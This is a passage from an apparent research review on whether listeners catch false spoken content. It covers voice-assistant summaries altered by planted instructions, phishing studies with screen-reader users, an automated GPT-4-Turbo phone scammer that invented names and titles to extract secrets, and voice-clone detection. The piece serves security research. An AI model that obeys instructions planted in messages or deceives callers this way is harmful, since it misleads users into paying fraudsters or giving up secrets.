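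The experiment also did not test whether people can detect a change. Participants heard only one version, on a subject chosen because they were unlikely to know about it, and could not look up the original headlines. In this way they were like the driver who hears only the summary about the invoice.

The sample was also narrow. Two thirds of the participants were between 18 and 22, and 58% called themselves liberal, against 13% who called themselves conservative. The rewording affected views of the government's response regardless of how often people used voice assistants. Its effects on the other two questions were not statistically significant among the most frequent users, but that group was only a fifth of the sample, so this is weak evidence that experience protects anyone.

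Despite these problems, it is useful to compare the size of this study's effect with that of hearing versus reading. Going by the study's figures, a randomly chosen person from one group would score higher than one from the other about 79% of the time on the question about the government's response. In Gaiser and Utz's comparison of hearing and reading, the figure was 57%. The questions and samples differ, but what an assistant says probably affects people's beliefs far more than whether they hear or read it. An attacker who can control the words of a summary already has most of the influence, and speech may add a little.

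### How often people question a written answer

Readers also accept much of what they are told. In Biswas and Lin's study, chatbot users questioned 28.7% of the checkable answers they replied to. Biswas and Lin divide these reactions into checking, where a user asks for a source or asks whether the chatbot is sure, and challenging, where a user says that the answer is wrong or proposes a different one.

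Conversations varied widely around the average. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five replies to checkable answers, users questioned over 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when users had opened by asking for technical help (14%) or information (12.4%) than when they had asked for help with writing (5.2%).

This may be partly because users can easily test technical advice, since a faulty command soon produces an error. They get no such quick feedback on a summary of messages. For example, a player who hears the wrong kick-off time finds out only on arriving at the pitch.

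People were more likely to ask for supporting evidence or object when an answer included a web address or suggested checking the evidence than when an otherwise similar answer did not. These features may encourage people to think critically, or chatbots may include them when a subject is already in dispute. The records are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Comparing the 28.7% with the Malexa results does not show that readers question answers while listeners accept them. In the laboratory, the Malexa participants heard three headlines and filled in a questionnaire, and they were not invited to ask the device for its source. The chatbot users had chosen their own topics and could reply at any time. Some of them may also have spoken their questions or listened to the answers, which a transcript might not show.

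The classification is also uncertain. A language model sorted the replies, and one person reviewed 200 it had labelled as checking and 200 it had labelled as challenging, agreeing with 89% and 92% of the labels respectively. Nobody measured how many sceptical replies the model had missed. The companies that run voice assistants could analyse spoken conversations in a similar way, and a low rate of follow-up questions there would be much better evidence than a comparison between these two studies.

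### Testing spoken summaries directly

None of these experiments played people a summary of messages from several senders. A new experiment could do so, modeled on the example of the supplier's invoice. Participants would work for a fictional company for several days and get to know its staff, suppliers and usual procedures through their messages. They would then use an assistant to catch up on new messages and decide what to do, and would earn a bonus for correct decisions.

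All participants would ask for the summary aloud and receive the same words, so that the exchange would be equally conversational for every group. One group would read the summary on a phone, where they could tap to see the original messages. A second would hear it with the same phone within reach, and a third would hear it without a screen. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of speech, and comparing the second and third would show how much a nearby screen helps.

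Most of the summaries should be accurate. If every third one contained an error, participants would soon start looking for errors, which people rarely do at home. The few faulty summaries would each contain a single insertion, omission or misattribution, because listeners may catch some types of error more easily than others. Researchers could also use the accurate summaries to check whether a group that catches more errors is better at spotting them or just distrusts every summary.

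The researchers should record what participants believe and what they do, including whether they open the original messages, ask the assistant a question, or phone the manager before paying. Afterwards, the researchers could ask participants who told them about the new bank account. A wrong answer would show that the participant still believed a false attribution, even if they had been too cautious to pay.

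Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. If 30% of readers and 20% of listeners caught a particular error, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could also put some participants in a driving simulator, since the people who most need a spoken summary are often doing something else.

If listeners with a phone in reach caught as many errors as readers did, makers could concentrate on giving people easy access to the originals. If they caught fewer, a transcript or a link on the phone would not be enough, and the spoken answer would have to change. The researchers should also recruit people who listen to synthetic speech every day, because they may notice things that first-time users of smart speakers miss.

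## What studies of screen-reader users show

Some people, most of them blind or with low vision, already listen for hours every day to a *screen reader*, software that speaks the contents of a screen. They were judging suspicious emails by ear long before voice assistants began to summarize them. Vision Australia (2025), which supports people with sight loss, warns that scams are harder to detect this way, because a listener has to go through the email line by line, while a sighted reader notices a messy layout or a dodgy logo at a glance.

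Of the groups researchers have observed, screen-reader users most closely resemble the listeners discussed so far. However, a screen reader speaks the sender's own text, while an assistant may speak a summary of it, and this difference affects everything that follows.

### Moving through an email by ear

A screen reader reads a page aloud from one point until the user stops it or moves on. Keyboard commands jump to the next line, heading, link or button, and practised users seldom listen to everything. Lau and Peterson (2023), in *A Research Framework and Initial Study of Browser Security*, describe earlier research in which blind people "scanned" websites with their ears, playing the speech at high speed and jumping between headings and links, much as a sighted reader skims.

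In Gmail on a computer, the message comes after a header containing the sender's name and address and many controls for replying, printing and labelling. Sighted readers can easily ignore the controls, but screen-reader users have to listen to them or skip them, and skipping them also skips anything else among them.

Yu, Ashok and colleagues (2023), in *Design and Evaluation of Inclusive Email Security Indicators*, watched 20 screen-reader users go through the same five emails and identified four habits:

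- One person heard emails from the inbox list, where a screen reader can speak the whole body of a message before the user opens it.
- Eight people opened the email and jumped straight to the body.
- Eight started in the header and moved down line by line, sometimes pressing the key so quickly that they cut the speech short.
- Eight started in the header and used commands that skip links.

Some people navigated different emails in different ways. What they heard also depended on labels in the page's code that mark text as a link or a heading. Someone who moves from link to link will not hear a warning that isn't labeled as a link, even if it is visible on the screen between two links.

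*A big phish is (not) in sight* (Janeiro, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Lisbon, drew on ten interviews, 59 forum posts and 14 laboratory sessions. It also found that participants paid attention to different things before and after opening an email. In the inbox, they discarded emails from unlikely senders and emails whose first words contained an odd request. Once they had opened a message, they often ignored the sender, went directly to the content and judged it safe because it sounded legitimate. A spoken summary takes listeners straight to the content, so they may never do the filtering that Janeiro's participants did in the inbox.

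### Gmail's warnings and a bell

Gmail adds a warning to some emails that its filters flag as suspicious but do not block. Yu and colleagues studied whether screen-reader users notice these warnings. They interviewed 21 people, designed a new warning with five of them, and tested it on the 20 other participants, whose habits are listed above.

The interviews gave the researchers reason to try a new design. At the time, Gmail offered a standard view and a plainer HTML view, which 12 of the 21 participants preferred. The HTML view did not show the warnings on the two phishing emails. Only two of the nine people who stayed in the standard view noticed a warning, one of them after the interviewer had asked whether the emails were genuine.

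In the new design, a bell rang when the user opened a suspicious email, so the alert would stand out from the screen reader's speech. A voice then announced a warning and gave a keyboard shortcut that opened the warning text over the whole page.

Participants played the assistant of a busy manager and sorted five emails. Three were fakes imitating Google, Apple and the streaming service Hulu, and the other two were genuine messages from a public library and a residential community. The researchers put warnings on the three fakes and, as a deliberate false alarm, on the library's email. Participants sorted the emails twice, once with Gmail's own warnings and once with the new ones, but the main comparison uses only the first round.

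Nine of the eleven people who began with the new design noticed all four warnings, compared with none of the nine who began with Gmail's. If the two designs worked equally well, chance would produce a split this lopsided only about once in 3,000 such tests. The other two people who began with the new design heard the bell but did not press the shortcut. One of them said they had not wanted anything to go wrong on the researchers' computer. Both took part before the researchers began explaining the shortcut in advance.

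Gmail's warnings worked poorly even though the researchers had told all the participants that some of the emails might carry a warning, a reminder that people don't get at home.

The position of a warning made a large difference. These figures for Gmail's own warnings combine both rounds:

| Gmail view | Warning | Position | People who missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Question-mark icon on the library's email | Header | 7 of 8 |
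| Standard | Question-mark icon on the false Hulu email | Header | 6 of 8 |
| Standard | Banners on the false Google and Apple emails | Start of the body | 0 of 8 |
| HTML | Text without a link label on the library's email | Header | 6 of 12 |

More than half of these 20 people had already gone through the same emails with the bell, so the figures may even overstate how well the warnings in the header worked.

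All eight people using the standard view noticed the warning banner when it was moved to the start of the email body, where they were already listening, even without a bell. The new design changed the sound, position and layout together, so the test cannot show how much the bell contributed. The bell also rang only when someone opened an email, so people who listened from the inbox list would not have heard it.

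Of the 20 participants, 18 included an audio warning in their favourite combination of features, but only two wanted the text to cover the whole page. One person complained that covering the page took away too much control.

### Noticing a warning and believing it

Yu and colleagues found that the new design made people notice more warnings but had no statistically significant effect on how well they told phishing from genuine email. With so few participants, the test could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The researchers also scored generously, counting an answer as correct if the person only suspected a phishing email and wanted to check further.

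In the group that began with Gmail's warnings, four of nine people identified all three phishing emails. The paper reports that this share rose to 64% when the same group switched to the new design, but 64% is not a possible share of nine people. It matches seven of eleven, so the figure may belong to the other group.

Five of the 20 participants accepted a phishing email as genuine despite noticing its warning. Some trusted the email's content or a sender's address that seemed familiar. One said that such warnings are sometimes wrong. Others thought the warning sounded uncertain because Gmail wrote only that a message "may not" have come from its apparent sender.

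The new design made warnings easier to notice, but it also led more people to believe a false one. Three of the eleven participants who began with it noticed the warning on the library's genuine email and took the email for phishing. None of the nine who began with Gmail's design made that mistake, probably because eight of them missed the warning.

Lau and Peterson found similar reasoning about the warning pages that web browsers show before opening a dangerous site. They visited eight blind or visually impaired people and showed them harmless examples. In six of 14 trials, the participant said they would ignore the warning if they knew the website. Two people trusted their antivirus software to catch anything harmful.

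The exact wording mattered a lot. One man was more willing to continue when told a site "could be unsafe" than when told it "is unsafe". Others could not tell where a button for closing the page would take them, and one wondered who would receive an error report. Six of the eight participants used Internet Explorer, which Microsoft has since retired, so the particular phrases are out of date.

Lau and Peterson point out that sighted people also ignore warnings about familiar sites and trust their antivirus software too much, so listening does not cause either habit. But an attacker gains that familiarity when an assistant announces a false message under a real contact's name.

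### Warnings in people's own email

In *Assessing Suspicious Emails with Banner Warnings Among Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sharevski and Zeidieh (2024) asked 21 people to use their own email accounts, devices and settings during an audio call, because people using a test account have little reason to care about someone else's mail. Eighteen used a screen reader and three used a magnifier. The researchers asked them to open messages in their spam or junk folders, both to protect their privacy and because warnings seldom appear in a main inbox.

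The researchers had also secretly triggered a real sign-up email from Amazon's cloud service, knowing that Gmail tended to wrongly flag it as phishing. It arrived with a warning for 14 of the 19 Gmail users.

Many participants missed or ignored the warning banners until the researchers directed them back. Nobody had missed banners of this kind in Yu and colleagues' test, but people in that test knew that warnings might appear. Participants who listened at high speed found it hard to tell a warning from part of the email's header. Several screen readers spoke the word "phishing" before the sender's name, but people were listening for the sender and subject at that point, and the extra word did not help them much.

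The listener hears Gmail's warning and the sender's text as one stream of speech, as with quotations in a spoken summary. One participant suggested a tone before and after each warning. Others wanted Gmail to explain why it marked a message, so they could recognize the same trick later.

Participants also had good reason to doubt the spam filter. They regularly found important mail in their spam folders, and one said that misplaced login codes had delayed signing in. After the first warning, some paid little attention to later ones and relied on the sender, the subject and their own judgment. But six of the 21 participants said they had fallen for phishing or spam in the past.

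The study shows more realistically how people treat warnings, but it has no detection rate to compare with Yu and colleagues' results. The main "phishing" email was genuine, and people who open a spam folder already expect something to be wrong. The researchers also recruited some participants from among their own acquaintances.

### Ten people and a request from the boss

*Investigating Phishing Threats in the Email Browsing Experience of Visually Impaired Individuals* (Khan, Atique and Javed, 2024) is the closest anyone has come to testing the example of the supplier's invoice. The researchers recruited 11 screen-reader users in Pakistan and analysed the results of ten, excluding one who also used magnification. Each participant played the head of a regional electricity company who had just returned from leave to ten emails, four of which were phishing. Participants used their own computers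 and screen readers, and believed the study was about accessibility.

Nobody caught all four phishing emails. Eight people caught at least one, including one who caught three, and two caught none. Seven recognized a common type of scam, a false alert about unusual activity on an email account.

Another email appeared to come from the company head's boss and asked for an invoice to be paid immediately and discreetly. The sender's address contained a string of random letters and digits, but all ten participants relied on the sender's name and agreed to pay. One said they could not make the boss angry.

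The deception worked because participants accepted a familiar name without checking the sender's address. It required neither an assistant nor planted instructions. Only four of the ten participants listened to any sender's address during the session. Drivers who hear "Ines says" are in a similar position, but they would have to ask for the address, while these participants could have heard it by pressing a few keys.

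The result was ten out of ten, but with a group this small, the true share could plausibly be as low as 70%. The participants were also spending an imaginary company's money, and some may have thought that a good manager in the game should obey the boss. Most importantly, no sighted people took the same test. Many sighted employees also pay false invoices, so the study cannot show how much of the failure came from listening.

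Participants' descriptions of themselves were a poor guide to their behavior. Nine of the ten described themselves as highly cautious about phishing. One participant who had just missed all four emails said that extreme care had always kept them safe.

### Spellings that sound right

Khan and colleagues planted several clues in the emails that a careful reader might see. One email misspelled the name of Pakistan's tax authority, but the misspelling sounded correct when read aloud, and participants did not notice it. Another email was entirely in capitals. Some screen readers change their tone for capitals, but people who listened at their usual high speed did not hear the difference.

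One participant had the screen reader speak a message letter by letter and caught spellings that the others missed, but said this takes too long for everyday use. Two people copied a suspicious link into another text box and checked it the same way.

In *Broken Access*, Akanda, Mahdad and Saxena (2025) had screen readers speak the web addresses of two American banks and altered versions with one letter doubled. They ran recordings of the speech through a speech-recognition program, and the transcripts of the genuine and altered addresses matched completely.

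Nobody listened to these recordings in the test, so the result shows only that a program could not tell the addresses apart. Speech-recognition programs tend to favor familiar words, and this one may have transcribed a slightly odd pronunciation as the bank's usual name. Human listeners have a similar tendency, and the people in Pakistan missed similar misspellings. Together, the two studies make it likely that most listeners would miss a doubled letter at normal speed.

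Akanda and colleagues used the same program to measure how well screen readers convey login instructions. They covered six screen readers and twelve methods of confirming a login, such as one-time codes, phone notifications and physical security keys. For each combination they could score, they compared the transcript of the speech with the text on the screen and called the degree of overlap "comprehensibility".

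Of 33 combinations, 22 scored below 50%, and scores ranged from 2% to 86%. An ordinary news article scored between 75% and 90%, so the transcription program could handle synthetic speech reasonably well. Some of the low scores reflect serious failures. Several screen readers could not speak the one-time code from certain apps at all, and a browser-based one could not read security messages that appeared outside the browser.

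The method measures "comprehensibility" by counting the words that two texts share, regardless of order, so it cannot fully show whether a listener would understand what they hear. Leaving out slogans and other text that nobody needs to hear on a login page lowers the score. Some screen readers spoke the code 1234 as "one thousand two hundred thirty-four", which may count as a mismatch even though a patient listener could still type in the right code. Conversely, a transcript that loses only the word "not" would score very well. Akanda and colleagues present their method as an inexpensive first check before tests with blind users, and the figures should be read that way.

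### When listening exposed a fraud

One older study suggests the opposite. As Yu and colleagues summarize it, Blythe, Petrie and Clark interviewed eight people with visual impairments in 2011 and concluded that they were better at identifying phishing emails. The interviewees were more cautious, and their screen readers helped them catch spelling and grammar mistakes.

Some of Sharevski and Zeidieh's participants described the same skill, listening for missing or extra letters, random numbers, strange punctuation and clumsy grammar. A typo that sighted readers correct automatically can become a nonsense word when a synthesizer pronounces it.

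The findings conflict less than they seem to, because listeners can hear a spelling error only if it changes how the word sounds. Khan and colleagues chose several of their misspellings because they would sound right, whereas many ordinary scam emails contain unplanned errors. Grammatical errors are harder to explain this way, because a missing word should be audible, yet only two of the ten people in Pakistan noticed one.

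People who explain in an interview how they spot phishing may describe what they do when they are most careful, and the gap between confidence and performance in Pakistan is a reason to treat such accounts with caution. But Khan and colleagues designed their emails to be difficult for listeners, so their results probably exaggerate how often people fail to spot everyday scams.

### What a summary does to these clues

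An assistant that summarizes an email writes new sentences. Language models rarely make spelling mistakes, and they smooth out clumsy writing without being asked. If a scam email contains three grammatical errors and a misspelled company name, its summary will probably contain none of them, so the listener hears a stranger's request in the same fluent prose as a message from the bank.

None of these studies tested summaries, so the last column of this table is a prediction:

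| Clue | What happened in the studies | What a fluent summary would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing letters, stray symbols or clumsy grammar | Some listeners used them to spot fraud, but only two of ten noticed a missing word | Remove them |
| A misspelling that sounds right | Listeners missed it at normal speed | Remove it, so that even spelling out the summary would not reveal it |
| Random characters in the sender's address | All ten people missed them in the boss's email | Leave out the address |
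| An offer that does not suit the recipient | One participant recognized car-insurance offers as fraud because blind people do not drive | Keep the clue if it mentions the offer |
| An email that consists only of an image | The screen reader had nothing to speak, which made one participant suspicious | Describe the image as if it were ordinary text, if the assistant can interpret images |
| A familiar sender's name | It reassured people | Keep the name |

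The summary would tend to leave out the clues that helped people but keep the name that misled them. It might also lose the message's tone. If the boss's email asks for discretion and the summary mentions only an unpaid invoice, the listener loses one of the better reasons to be suspicious.

Attackers can also use a language model to polish the email itself, so odd wording is becoming a weaker clue for everyone, including people who hear or read the original.

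Software could make up for some of this loss. A program can compare two addresses letter by letter, which a listener cannot do by ear, and could easily have detected that the boss's message came from an unfamiliar address. This helps the listener only if the assistant mentions it.

### How far the comparison goes

Screen-reader users can go back, slow the speech down, or have a suspicious word spelled out, and each time they hear more of what the sender wrote. Someone who hears a summary can't check the sender's text this way, because the assistant would spell the word as it appears in the summary, which may differ from the original.

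Even a screen reader, which speaks text without rewording it, can mislead a listener about what a message or page contains and where the words came from. Akanda and colleagues placed false text over a genuine security message, and three of the four desktop screen readers they tested read out the false text. The fourth, NVDA, read the genuine message underneath.

Practice makes screen-reader users harder to compare with drivers who use a voice assistant. People who have used a screen reader for years can follow speech that a newcomer would find unintelligible, and they know where errors are likely. They also skip more, which is why so many of them missed the warning icon in Gmail's header. Drivers can't press a key to skip part of an assistant's answer, so a short warning at the start might reach more of them than the icon reached Gmail users, as long as the assistant included one.

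Most participants sat at a computer or held a phone and had agreed to spend up to two hours handling email, whereas someone listening to a voice assistant may be driving or cooking.

The people in these studies did not represent screen-reader users as a whole. Six of the 20 in Yu and colleagues' main test were computer engineers, and 17 were men. The studies each observed between eight and 21 people at a time, and several recruited participants through friends and acquaintances. Such small groups can show how a false message fools a listener, for instance when the listener skips a header or trusts a name. To measure how much listening adds to the risk, researchers would need to give sighted readers the same emails, which none of the studies of the past few years did.

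Many blind people also use voice assistants, and they may be better able to check a summary than a sighted driver is. If something seems suspicious, they can open the original message in their screen reader and move through it quickly.

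## What voice phishing and voice cloning experiments show

A phone call leaves no original message to check afterwards. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people prove their identity to government services, describes participants who relied on the telephone as their main accessible way to deal with the US Social Security Administration. One participant feared that voice might be the channel most exposed to AI. Another described calls that used AI-generated voices to fake family emergencies, and said a neighbor had lost $15,000 to such a scheme.

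*Voice phishing* is the use of spoken conversation, usually a phone call, to trick someone into revealing secrets, sending money or taking some other action. The fraudster may use a *voice clone*, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. Researchers have tested whether people do what a deceptive caller asks and, mostly in separate experiments, whether they can tell whose voice they are hearing. People's ability to identify a voice is less closely connected to whether they comply than one might expect.

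### Automated calls to an invented company

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) describe a system that phones people and talks to them using speech recognition, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo model and a synthetic voice. They recruited 240 people online to play the secretary of a fictional company. Each participant had a page of company information, some of it sensitive, and answered three calls.

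Two of the callers made harmless requests, such as asking for a delivery address. The third tried to obtain a secret, either the chief executive's direct phone number, the secretary's social security number, or the secretary's username and password. The calls came in random order. Participants did not know that the callers were machines or that one of them was malicious.

The researchers ran the experiment in four waves of 60 people and strengthened the warning each time. Subtracting the failed calls that they list from the 20 people assigned to each secret gives this breakdown:

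| Wave | Instructions to participants | Gave the phone number (of 20) | Gave the social security number (of 20) | Gave the password (of 20) | Total (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Be professional | 18 | 14 | 14 | 46 (77%) |
| 2 | Do not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 17 | 10 | 8 | 35 (58%) |
| 3 | The same, with examples of sensitive information | 8 | 8 | 7 | 23 (38%) |
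| 4 | Fraudsters have already attacked the company by phone | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 (33%) |

Of the 240 participants, 124 (52%) disclosed the secret. The general warning in the second wave reduced password disclosures from 14 to 8 but hardly affected phone number disclosures, which fell only when the instructions listed direct phone numbers as sensitive. Some participants in the first two waves may therefore have given the number away because they didn't know it was a secret. The small drop between the last two waves could easily be due to chance.

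Of the 116 people who did not disclose the secret, 48 put the caller off without refusing outright, for example by saying that a colleague could help or that the caller should send an email. A secretary can do this without recognizing the fraud, by following a procedure that also applies to honest callers.

Successful attacks lasted 92 seconds on average. Based on the paper's figures, failed ones averaged about 127 seconds. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that a longer conversation gives people more chances to notice something wrong. But people who are already suspicious may also lengthen the call by asking more questions. When participants asked questions, the system sometimes invented a name, a job title or contact details to reassure them.

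### Role-play, invented secrets and real calls

These percentages are a poor guide to what would happen in a real office. Nobody lost anything by disclosing a fictional password, and participants may have thought they were being paid to answer callers' questions. They had also known the company for only a few minutes. But all of them had told the recruitment platform they were willing to take part in studies involving deception, which may have made them more suspicious than most people.

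Participants' real workplace habits did not always protect them. One participant gave the caller the fictional chief executive's number, but later commented that the IT company they worked for never gives out its chief executive's direct number by phone.

The decline from wave to wave is stronger evidence than any single percentage, because the same limitations applied throughout. The comparison is still imperfect, since the researchers recruited the waves one after another rather than assigning people to them at random. The experiment also had no human callers, so it cannot show whether a machine is better or worse at voice phishing than an ordinary fraudster.

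A field experiment can test whether people reveal real secrets rather than invented ones. Tu and colleagues (2019) made automated scam calls to 3,000 people at a university who did not know about the experiment. A faked caller ID significantly affected whether people revealed their social security information. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that people often comply with scam calls even after expressing suspicion. The calls predate language models that can hold a conversation, so they test the effect of the caller's story and apparent number more than conversational skill.

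GPT-4-Turbo is several generations old. About three quarters of Figueiredo and colleagues' participants noticed delays before the system replied, and some complained that it interrupted them. Newer systems respond faster and sound more natural, so repeating the experiment might produce more disclosures. But people have also had two more years to get used to the idea that a caller may be a machine, which could have the opposite effect.

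### Recognizing a machine and answering anyway

After the calls, the researchers told participants that they had been talking to AI and asked when they had suspected it. About 82% said they had realized immediately or after a few exchanges. At least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed a secret must have been in this group.

Some of these people may have overestimated how quickly they noticed, because they answered after learning the truth. Others may have become suspicious during one of the harmless calls. People could also recognize a machine without suspecting fraud, because honest companies use automated callers. A secretary might reasonably give a delivery firm's machine the same help they would give its human staff.

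Participants who rated the voice as more realistic were somewhat more likely to disclose the secret, with a rank correlation of about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Voice assistants are an extreme case of this separation between realism and disclosure, because their users know from the start that they are listening to a machine.

### Judging whether two voices belong to one person

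Recognizing the speaker matters more when the caller claims to be a specific person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service from ElevenLabs. They played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners, who decided whether both clips came from the same person. They did not tell these listeners that some voices were synthetic.

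When a real clip was paired with a clone of the same person's voice, the median listener judged 83.3% of the pairs to be the same person. The median was 100% for two real clips of one person and 11.1% for real clips of two people with similar voices, so listeners were not answering "same" every time.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on real, cloned and blended voices of 100 public figures. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person in 59% of responses. But they did so in only 69% of responses when both clips were real and came from different recordings of one speaker.

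The difference between the two studies is probably largely due to the recordings. Barrington and colleagues' speakers answered a series of prompts through the same web application, so their real clips would have sounded much alike. Tang and Groh took their clips from different interviews and podcasts, where the microphone, room and speaker's mood can change. When they played two segments of a single recording, listeners answered "same" 91% of the time.

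In both studies, listeners accepted the clones about five sixths as often as they accepted genuine clips of the same speaker. The comparison between the studies is approximate because one reports medians and the other averages, and because they used different cloning services.

Tang and Groh's results also make it harder to recommend that people hang up when a familiar voice sounds slightly wrong. Their listeners heard one real speaker as two different people in 31% of responses, so people who followed this advice strictly would hang up on many genuine callers. Fraudsters can exploit the same uncertainty by blaming a bad connection for how they sound.

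### Judging whether a voice is human

Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 listeners directly whether voices were real. The listeners correctly identified 60.8% of clones and 67.4% of real recordings, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared voice clones with generic AI voices, which do not copy a particular person. Each of its three experiments had 50 native English speakers living in the UK. In the third, listeners heard human voices, clones and generic AI voices.

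| Experiment | Listeners | AI voices called human | Real voices called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 300 | 39.2% | 67.4% |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic AI voices only | 50 | 41% | 81% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 50 | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, all types | 50 | 70% for clones, 39% for generic voices | 72% |

In Lavan and colleagues' study, listeners could hardly distinguish voice clones from real people. They also called the same real voices human less often when the other voices were clones (62% of the time) than when they were generic AI voices (81%).

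The way the researchers prepared the clips may have made the task harder, because they removed background noise and breaths from all the recordings and regenerated clones that had obvious faults. A fraudster could also pick the best clips in advance, but would have less chance to do so during a live call.

Bhatti and colleagues used phishing calls, where the wording itself might arouse suspicion. They played 22 people in the United States 16 short clips of the openings of scam calls. Humans recorded eight of the clips, and two generic AI voices spoke the same scripts in the other eight. Participants identified 37.5% of the clips correctly.

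That figure is less dramatic than it looks. Participants could answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong, so it is misleading to compare the result with the 50% expected from guessing. A separate analysis provides better evidence that people could barely tell the two types of voice apart, but it used a small group of participants and only four voices, two of them human.

The reasons participants gave for their answers help explain their mistakes. Many took pauses, filler words and emotion as signs of a human speaker, but the scripts contained the same hesitations for every speaker, and the researchers had adjusted the AI voices to sound calm or urgent. Some participants labeled a clip as AI because they assumed that banks use automated callers. The nine participants with cybersecurity training did little better than the whole group, misclassifying 9.6 of the 16 clips on average.

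A much larger study suggests that people increasingly mistake real voices for fake ones. According to ValidSoft's *AI Voices Are Getting Better* (2026), Müller and Choong tested 1,768 people, who recognized 71.2% of fake voices, about as many as in 2021 (72.9%). Accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. ValidSoft sells voice security products and has an interest in showing that people need help, but Lavan and colleagues' results also show that exposure to good clones can easily make people doubt real voices.

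### Voices that listeners know

Most of the listeners in these experiments did not know the speakers personally. Barrington and colleagues and Lavan and colleagues used strangers' voices. Tang and Groh used public figures and asked listeners to pick the first speaker's name from a list of four. In 78% of judgments, the listener chose the wrong name or didn't know. Even a listener who recognizes an actor's voice has probably not had years of regular conversation with the actor, as they may have had with a sister.

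*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* compares how friends and strangers rate recorded and cloned voices. The researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Of these people, 47 rated clips of their own voice and their friend's, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. Strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy than the recordings. People who knew the voices found the clones less trustworthy or about the same, and gave higher ratings when a clone seemed closer to the original.

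This gives some reason to hope that relatives would notice a poor clone. But the participants rated voices in an experiment, and no caller was telling them that someone had been in an accident. A relative who heard such news might ignore the impression that the voice was a little less trustworthy than usual, especially on a noisy line.

### What the fraud figures count

Official statistics show that impersonation scams are common and cause large losses, but they give little information about how many use cloned voices. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) received more than 1 million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with reported losses of $3.5 billion, nearly 20% more than the year before. The reports cover text messages, emails and social media as well as calls. Reports of government imposters rose by 40%, partly because of texts demanding payment of fake road tolls.

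According to Quartz (2026), about four in five people who reported an imposter scam had lost no money, and the median loss among the others was $700. The share of all targets who resist could be higher or lower, since many people who ignore a scam never report it and some victims are too embarrassed to do so.

The FBI began counting AI-related complaints separately in its report for 2025. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that these complaints involved $893 million in losses. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports 22,364 AI-related complaints out of more than 1 million overall, and total losses of $20.877 billion. AI-related complaints therefore accounted for about 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses.

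The AI total covers any complaint that mentioned AI, whether the criminal used a cloned voice, a fake video or a chatbot. Of that total, $632 million came from investment fraud, which leaves $261 million for all other types of crime. The FBI believes the AI figures may be too low, which is plausible because a victim who never realizes a voice was synthetic will not mention AI.

The two agencies also receive different reports. IC3, the FBI's complaint center, puts losses to government impersonation in 2025 at $797.9 million, while Quartz gives the FTC's figure as about $920 million. Some victims may have reported to both, so adding the totals could count some losses twice.

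In May 2025, the FBI warned that impostors were sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials. The FTC advises people who receive a demand for an unpaid toll to contact the toll agency through a number or website they know is real. Following the same advice would have protected the accountant who heard that a supplier had changed banks. None of these statistics has a category for false statements by a voice assistant.

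### How a caller differs from an assistant

A fraudulent caller is usually a stranger who has to earn trust. In Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment, 46% of participants rated the callers as mostly or highly credible, and those who disclosed secrets gave higher ratings than those who did not. An assistant has an advantage over such a caller because its user has already heard it read many genuine messages and chose to ask it for the next one.

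Experiments with cloned voices show how unreliably people detect clones over the phone, but the success rates in those experiments do not apply to an assistant's summary. The assistant uses its own voice for every message, so even someone who could spot every clone of Ines's voice could not tell by ear that the words "Ines says" were false.

An obviously synthetic voice may not make people wary either. In Lavan and colleagues' first experiment, listeners rated generic AI voices as less real than human voices but slightly more trustworthy, at an average of 57.9 out of 100 compared with 53.8. The voices read sentences about rainbows, so this is only weak evidence of how people would respond to a voice asking for money.

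A caller, whether a person or a language model, can also detect hesitation, answer objections and rephrase the request. A short summary usually gives its false statement only once. If the listener asks a question, planted text still in the model's input may influence the reply, but the attacker has to anticipate the question when writing the text.

A caller also receives the secret as soon as the victim says it. If a driver says a password after hearing a false summary, only the assistant hears it. The attacker has to get the assistant to pass it on, or persuade the driver to do something else later, such as upload documents to a folder, as in SafeBreach's demonstration. The driver therefore has more time to have doubts or run into the real contact, and feels less social pressure than on a call because nobody is waiting on the line for an answer.

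These differences work in opposite directions and their sizes are unknown, so neither the 77% in Figueiredo and colleagues' first wave nor the 33% in their last is a reliable estimate of the share of listeners who would obey a false message from an assistant. The effect of the warnings probably transfers better, because a rule such as "never change a supplier's bank details without phoning the supplier" works whether the request comes from a caller, an email or an assistant.

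Figueiredo and colleagues estimated that an attacker would pay about $0.39 per voice phishing call, or between $0.50 and $1.16 per success, depending on how well the victims had been warned. A planted notification can cost less to send, but it works only if the recipient asks an assistant to read it and the model follows the instructions in it.

A recorded call to New Hampshire voters resembles a false summary more closely than an interactive scam does. Barrington and colleagues recount that in January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters are thought to have received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The recording could not answer questions and did not ask for secret information. It relied on a trusted name and a single instruction. Unlike a false summary, it also required the attackers to imitate a voice, which a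 political consultant paid a magician $150 to produce.

Some families protect themselves against such imitations with a code word. One participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* had agreed on code words with relatives to recognize genuine emergency calls. This works because the person who answers can ask the caller for the word. Someone who hears a summary of a message would have to contact the supposed sender to ask for it, and could then just ask whether the message is genuine.

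### Assistants that speak in someone else's voice

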